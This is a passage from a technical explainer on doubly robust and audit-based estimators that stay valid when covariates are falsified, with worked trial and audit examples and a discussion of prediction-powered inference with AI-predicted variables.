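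The inverse propensity appears again when the target is a treatment effect. For effects on conditional quantiles, such as the median among people with the same covariates, Escanciano and Gazzei's correction limits the contribution of an extreme outcome but divides that limited contribution by the probability of the treatment the person received.

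## When does a doubly robust estimator stay valid however the covariates were corrupted?

In observational data, the analyst has to estimate the propensity score from covariates that may be false. If an experimenter assigns treatment at random with known probabilities, the propensity model, one of the estimator's two models, is correct by design, however the covariates were corrupted. With observational data, the analyst can get similar protection by obtaining the true covariates for a random sample of records.

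### Randomised trials

Suppose a computer assigns each patient to treatment with probability p. Let h(x̃) be any prediction of the outcome under treatment from the recorded covariates x̃. AIPW estimates the mean outcome under treatment by averaging

h(x̃) + (T/p)(y − h(x̃)).

The assignment does not depend on the covariates or on how a patient would fare, so T/p averages 1 for every patient. The two h terms therefore cancel on average, leaving the mean outcome under treatment.

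This argument requires that nobody changes the covariates after assignment and that the analyst fits h to other records. If h memorised the treated patients' outcomes, their residuals would be zero, and the weighted term could not correct h's predictions for anyone else. *Estimands and estimation in trials with time trends* (2026) notes that when treatment arms open and close at different times, the analyst has to extrapolate the assignment probabilities to estimate an effect in a period when an arm was closed.

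False covariates still make the estimate less precise. In a variant of the earlier hospital example, the hospital assigns each of the 1,000 patients to treatment with probability one half. As before, severity alone determines complications and treatment has no effect. All four estimates in the table are unbiased.

| Recorded severity | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Right for everyone | 0 |
| Wrong for a random 10 percent | 0.019 |
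| Not used | 0.032 |
| Reversed for everyone, with an outcome model from correct data | 0.063 |

In the last row, using the false covariates makes the estimate less precise than using no covariates, but does not bias it. In the observational version of this example, 10 percent random errors biased the estimate by 0.28.

In *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models*, De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2025) use this guarantee to bring untrusted predictions into a trial. They use several large AI models to predict each participant's response, then compute one AIPW estimate from each model's predictions and another from an ordinary outcome model. They average these estimates with weights that minimise the estimated variance. In large samples, the combined estimate is at least as precise as the best of the individual estimates, however biased the predictions are. In samples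 of 75 participants from real experiments, the combined estimate matched the precision of the standard estimate with up to 20 percent fewer participants.

### When randomisation does not protect

Someone who alters covariates after seeing the assignments can bias a properly randomised trial. Suppose the hospital's trial has 250 patients in each combination of treatment and severity. The adversary records 50 treated mild patients as severe and 50 untreated severe patients as mild. Among patients recorded as severe, 83 percent of the treated and all of the untreated have complications. Among those recorded as mild, none of the treated and 17 percent of the untreated do. AIPW with the correct treatment probability of one half then gives an effect of −0.17. The simple difference in complication rates between treated and untreated patients is still zero, because it does not use the covariates.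 A large gap between the adjusted and unadjusted estimates is therefore a warning sign.

Many trials also use covariates to make the treatment groups similar. In *Covariate Balancing Methods for Randomized Controlled Trials Are Not Adversarially Robust*, Babaei, Alemohammad and Baraniuk (2021) studied a dishonest researcher who picks one of the many assignments that balance the groups well. Their benchmark, based on a trial with premature infants, includes each child's outcome both with and without treatment. Some almost perfectly balanced assignments had errors more than six times the standard deviation under random assignment, and one had a larger error than any of a million random assignments. Enlarging the trial reduces chance errors but did not reduce these worst-case errors.

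A real researcher cannot see both outcomes for any one person. When Babaei and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes from the results of one earlier assignment, the attack's average error fell to 1.5 standard deviations, about a fifth of the worst case. Before a trial starts, a researcher would not have those results either. The covariates in this attack are all genuine, and it works because the researcher chose the assignment, which makes the reported probability of one half false.

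False covariates can have a similar effect if they influence the assignment. In Pocock's method, participants arrive one at a time, and each is more likely to join the group that improves the balance. If the rule has no random element, a recruiter who knows the previous assignments could choose a participant's group by entering a false covariate. Babaei and colleagues found that, under such a rule, the order of arrival alone could produce their worst-case assignments.

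If treatment assignment is still partly random, the analyst can correct for the manipulation by using the probabilities the rule applied. Suppose false entries give 500 mild patients an 80 percent chance of treatment and 500 severe patients a 20 percent chance. If every severe patient and no mild patient has complications, with or without treatment, the expected complication rates are 20 percent among the treated and 80 percent among the untreated. Weighting by the recorded probabilities gives 50 percent in both groups. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) develops AIPW for trials of this kind, in which each probability depends on the trial's history but is known. Weighting cannot help if the probability is 0 or 1.

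### Auditing a random sample

In observational data, nobody has randomised the treatment, but the analyst can randomise which records to check. Suppose the analyst selects each record with a known probability π and finds its true covariates, for example by having an independent doctor examine the patient. (Kim (2026), in *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation*, uses "audit" for the calculation described earlier of how far planted records could move an estimate, which involves no checking of true values.)

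Let R be 1 for audited records and 0 for the rest. Let ψ be a record's term in the equation that the analyst would solve with the true covariates. For OLS, ψ = x(y − x′β). Let h be any prediction of ψ from the recorded values, such as the same expression with x̃ in place of x. The audited estimate solves

Σ [h_i + (R_i/π)(ψ_i − h_i)] = 0.

R/π has mean 1 for every record, so the h terms cancel on average and the left side has mean Σψ_i for any h. This is the AIPW formula with "audited" in place of "treated". Unlike the methods that use repeated measurements, it requires no assumption about how the false values arose, so it stays valid even if the adversary chose them after seeing the treatments and outcomes.

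For a treatment effect, ψ can be the AIPW score calculated from true covariates, minus the effect. In the observational hospital example, auditing a random fifth of the patients would centre the estimate on zero, both for random errors and for the deliberate pattern that gave −0.11. But an audit only recovers the true values of covariates in the data, so the analyst still needs to have measured every confounder, and one of the two models must be right given the true values.

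Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao (1994), in *Estimation of Regression Coefficients When Some Regressors are not Always Observed*, worked out the general theory for regressions in which some covariates are missing, by design or by accident, with probabilities that the analyst knows or can model. An audit fits this description because the true covariates are missing from every unaudited record, while the recorded ones are extra variables that help to predict them. Robins and colleagues derived a class of weighted estimators and showed that the best of them reaches the lowest possible large-sample variance. Horvitz and Thompson proposed the weighting for survey sampling in 1952 (Davidian, 2017). According to Bang and Robins (2005), the proof that these estimators are doubly robust followed in 1999.

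### How many audits a good prediction replaces

If h explains a share ρ² of the variance of ψ and the analyst scales it optimally, the variance of the estimate, relative to using the audited records alone, is

1 − (1 − π)ρ².

Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this formula for their estimator in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*. With 10,000 records and 500 audits, π is 0.05. If h explains 80 percent of the variance, the ratio is 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the estimate is as precise as one from about 2,080 audits (500/0.24) without predictions.

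| Share of variance explained by h | Equivalent number of audits |
|---|---|
| 0% | 500 |
| 50% | 950 |
| 80% | 2,080 |
| 95% | 5,130 |
| 100% | 10,000 |

An adversary who scrambles the covariates can therefore reduce the precision to that of 500 audits but, in large samples, no further. This limit depends on scaling h by a factor that the analyst estimates from the audited records. If h is unrelated to ψ but equally variable, the factor shrinks it towards zero, whereas using h unscaled gives the precision of only about 260 audits.

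The analyst can also give some records a higher chance of being audited than others, replacing π with each record's own audit probability. *Flexible and Efficient Estimation of Causal Effects with Error-Prone Exposures* (2024) allows this probability to depend on the recorded covariates, the recorded treatment and the outcome. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 records look suspicious and account for 90 percent of the total squared difference between ψ and h. Auditing 250 of these and 250 of the other 9,000, instead of spreading the 500 audits evenly, reduces the variance added by incomplete auditing by about two thirds.

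### Covariates and labels produced by machines

Most recent work on such audits concerns machine errors rather than fraud. Researchers use AI to estimate a variable for every record and check a small sample by hand. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) gave this approach its current name. To estimate a mean, the method adds the average error found in the checked sample to the average prediction. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points out that survey statisticians published the same formula in 1976.

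Kluger and colleagues extend the approach to regressions with machine-predicted covariates. They fit the regression three times: to the predicted values in the unchecked records, to the predicted values in the checked records, and to the true values in the checked records. The basic estimate is the first result plus the third minus the second. In the earlier example with 1,000 false diagnosis codes, the recorded codes give about $2,730 and the true ones $3,000, so on average the method gives 2,730 + (3,000 − 2,730) = $3,000. The correction can also use a scaling factor, as above.

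In one test, they regressed house prices on income, road length and the brightness of night-time lights in 40,000 areas of about one square kilometre. They had true values of all the covariates for 1,500 areas, and predictions of brightness and road length from daytime satellite images for the rest. Treating the predictions as true consistently overestimated the coefficient for brightness. Using only the 1,500 areas gave an unbiased but imprecise estimate, which was sometimes further off than the biased one. The combined estimate was approximately unbiased and more precise. Across seven experiments, which also included census data with predicted disability status, the 90 percent confidence intervals contained the true coefficient in about 90 percent of trials or slightly more.

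Design-based supervised learning applies the audit equation to labels that AI assigns to documents. Even accurate labels need correction. In a simulation in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), 90 percent of the labels were right, but a regression that treated them all as right had 95 percent confidence intervals that contained the true coefficient only 40 percent of the time. The labels are usually responses rather than covariates, but the argument for the audit equation is the same.

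A correction that is valid for one quantity may not be valid for another. Mozer considers a trial in which an AI scores students' essays and the analyst applies one average correction to both the treated and control groups. If the AI scores the treated students' essays half a point too low and the control students' essays correctly, the shared correction cancels when the analyst subtracts one group's mean from the other's. The estimated effect is then half a point too low, however many essays people check. Calculating a separate correction for each group removes this bias.

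Two further mistakes make confidence intervals too narrow. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes the first, which is training the prediction model on the same records that the analyst uses for the correction. The model's errors on those records then look too small. The second is checking whole clusters of records, such as every patient in a few hospitals, but calculating the interval as if the analyst had selected each record separately.

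### What the audit has to get right

The adversary must not be able to predict which records the analyst will audit. A provider who learns which 500 files an auditor will open can correct those and leave the rest false. The audit then finds no errors, so the estimate keeps its full bias and the confidence interval does not reflect it. To prevent this, the analyst can store a fixed copy of the data before drawing the audit sample, just as researchers running a trial should fix its covariates before assigning treatment.

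The analyst also needs to know each record's chance of selection, which must be above zero. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, warn that their method may fail if reviewers chose cases by undocumented rules or never checked some kinds of cases. They recommend checking some items even when two reviewers agree, because both may have made the same mistake.

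Finally, the audit must find the true values. Chew and Williams simulated a regression with a true slope of 1 in which the audit relied on the majority vote of two error-prone reviewers. The estimated slopes were on average 0.41 to 0.85 too low, and none of the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value. Their remedy is to have an expert check a random sample of the reviewed items. The analyst uses the results to correct the reviewers' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the machine's. With this remedy, 94 to 96 percent of the intervals contained the true value. When the reviewers' labels contained useful information, the remedy also reduced the typical error by 10 to 17 percent compared with using the expert's labels alone. Any bias in the expert's labels remains in the estimate.

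Fraud makes the true diagnoses harder to recover. The Villages Health System reportedly added diagnoses to its patients' files, so an auditor who compared the files with the billing codes might have found that they agreed. If an audit detects only 60 percent of the 1,000 false codes in the earlier example, the corrected estimate is about $2,885 instead of $3,000. A new examination or an independent laboratory result would be a better check than the provider's notes.

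Even a perfect audit can give a poor estimate when errors are rare or extreme. If 10 of 10,000 records are false and the analyst audits a random 5 percent, the audit has a 60 percent chance of missing all 10. Suppose one false record has an h of 10,000, while ψ and h are usually around 1. That record shifts the average by 1 if the audit misses it and by −19 if the audit includes it, because the correction overshoots. These shifts average zero over repeated audits, but any single audit leaves the estimate off by one or the other.

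Because the equation is valid for any h, the analyst can calculate h from ranks or capped values of the recorded covariates without bias. If no h exceeds 5 in size, the false values in a single record can shift the average by at most about 0.01. The ranks affect only the predictions, so the coefficients keep their original units. More frequent auditing of records with unusual covariates also helps. However, genuine outliers still enter ψ at their full values, and so do false outcomes unless the audit checks those too.

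An audit can also correct for invented patients, because the analyst can set ψ to zero for any audited record that doesn't correspond to a real person. It cannot correct for genuine records that an adversary deleted, because they can't be sampled.
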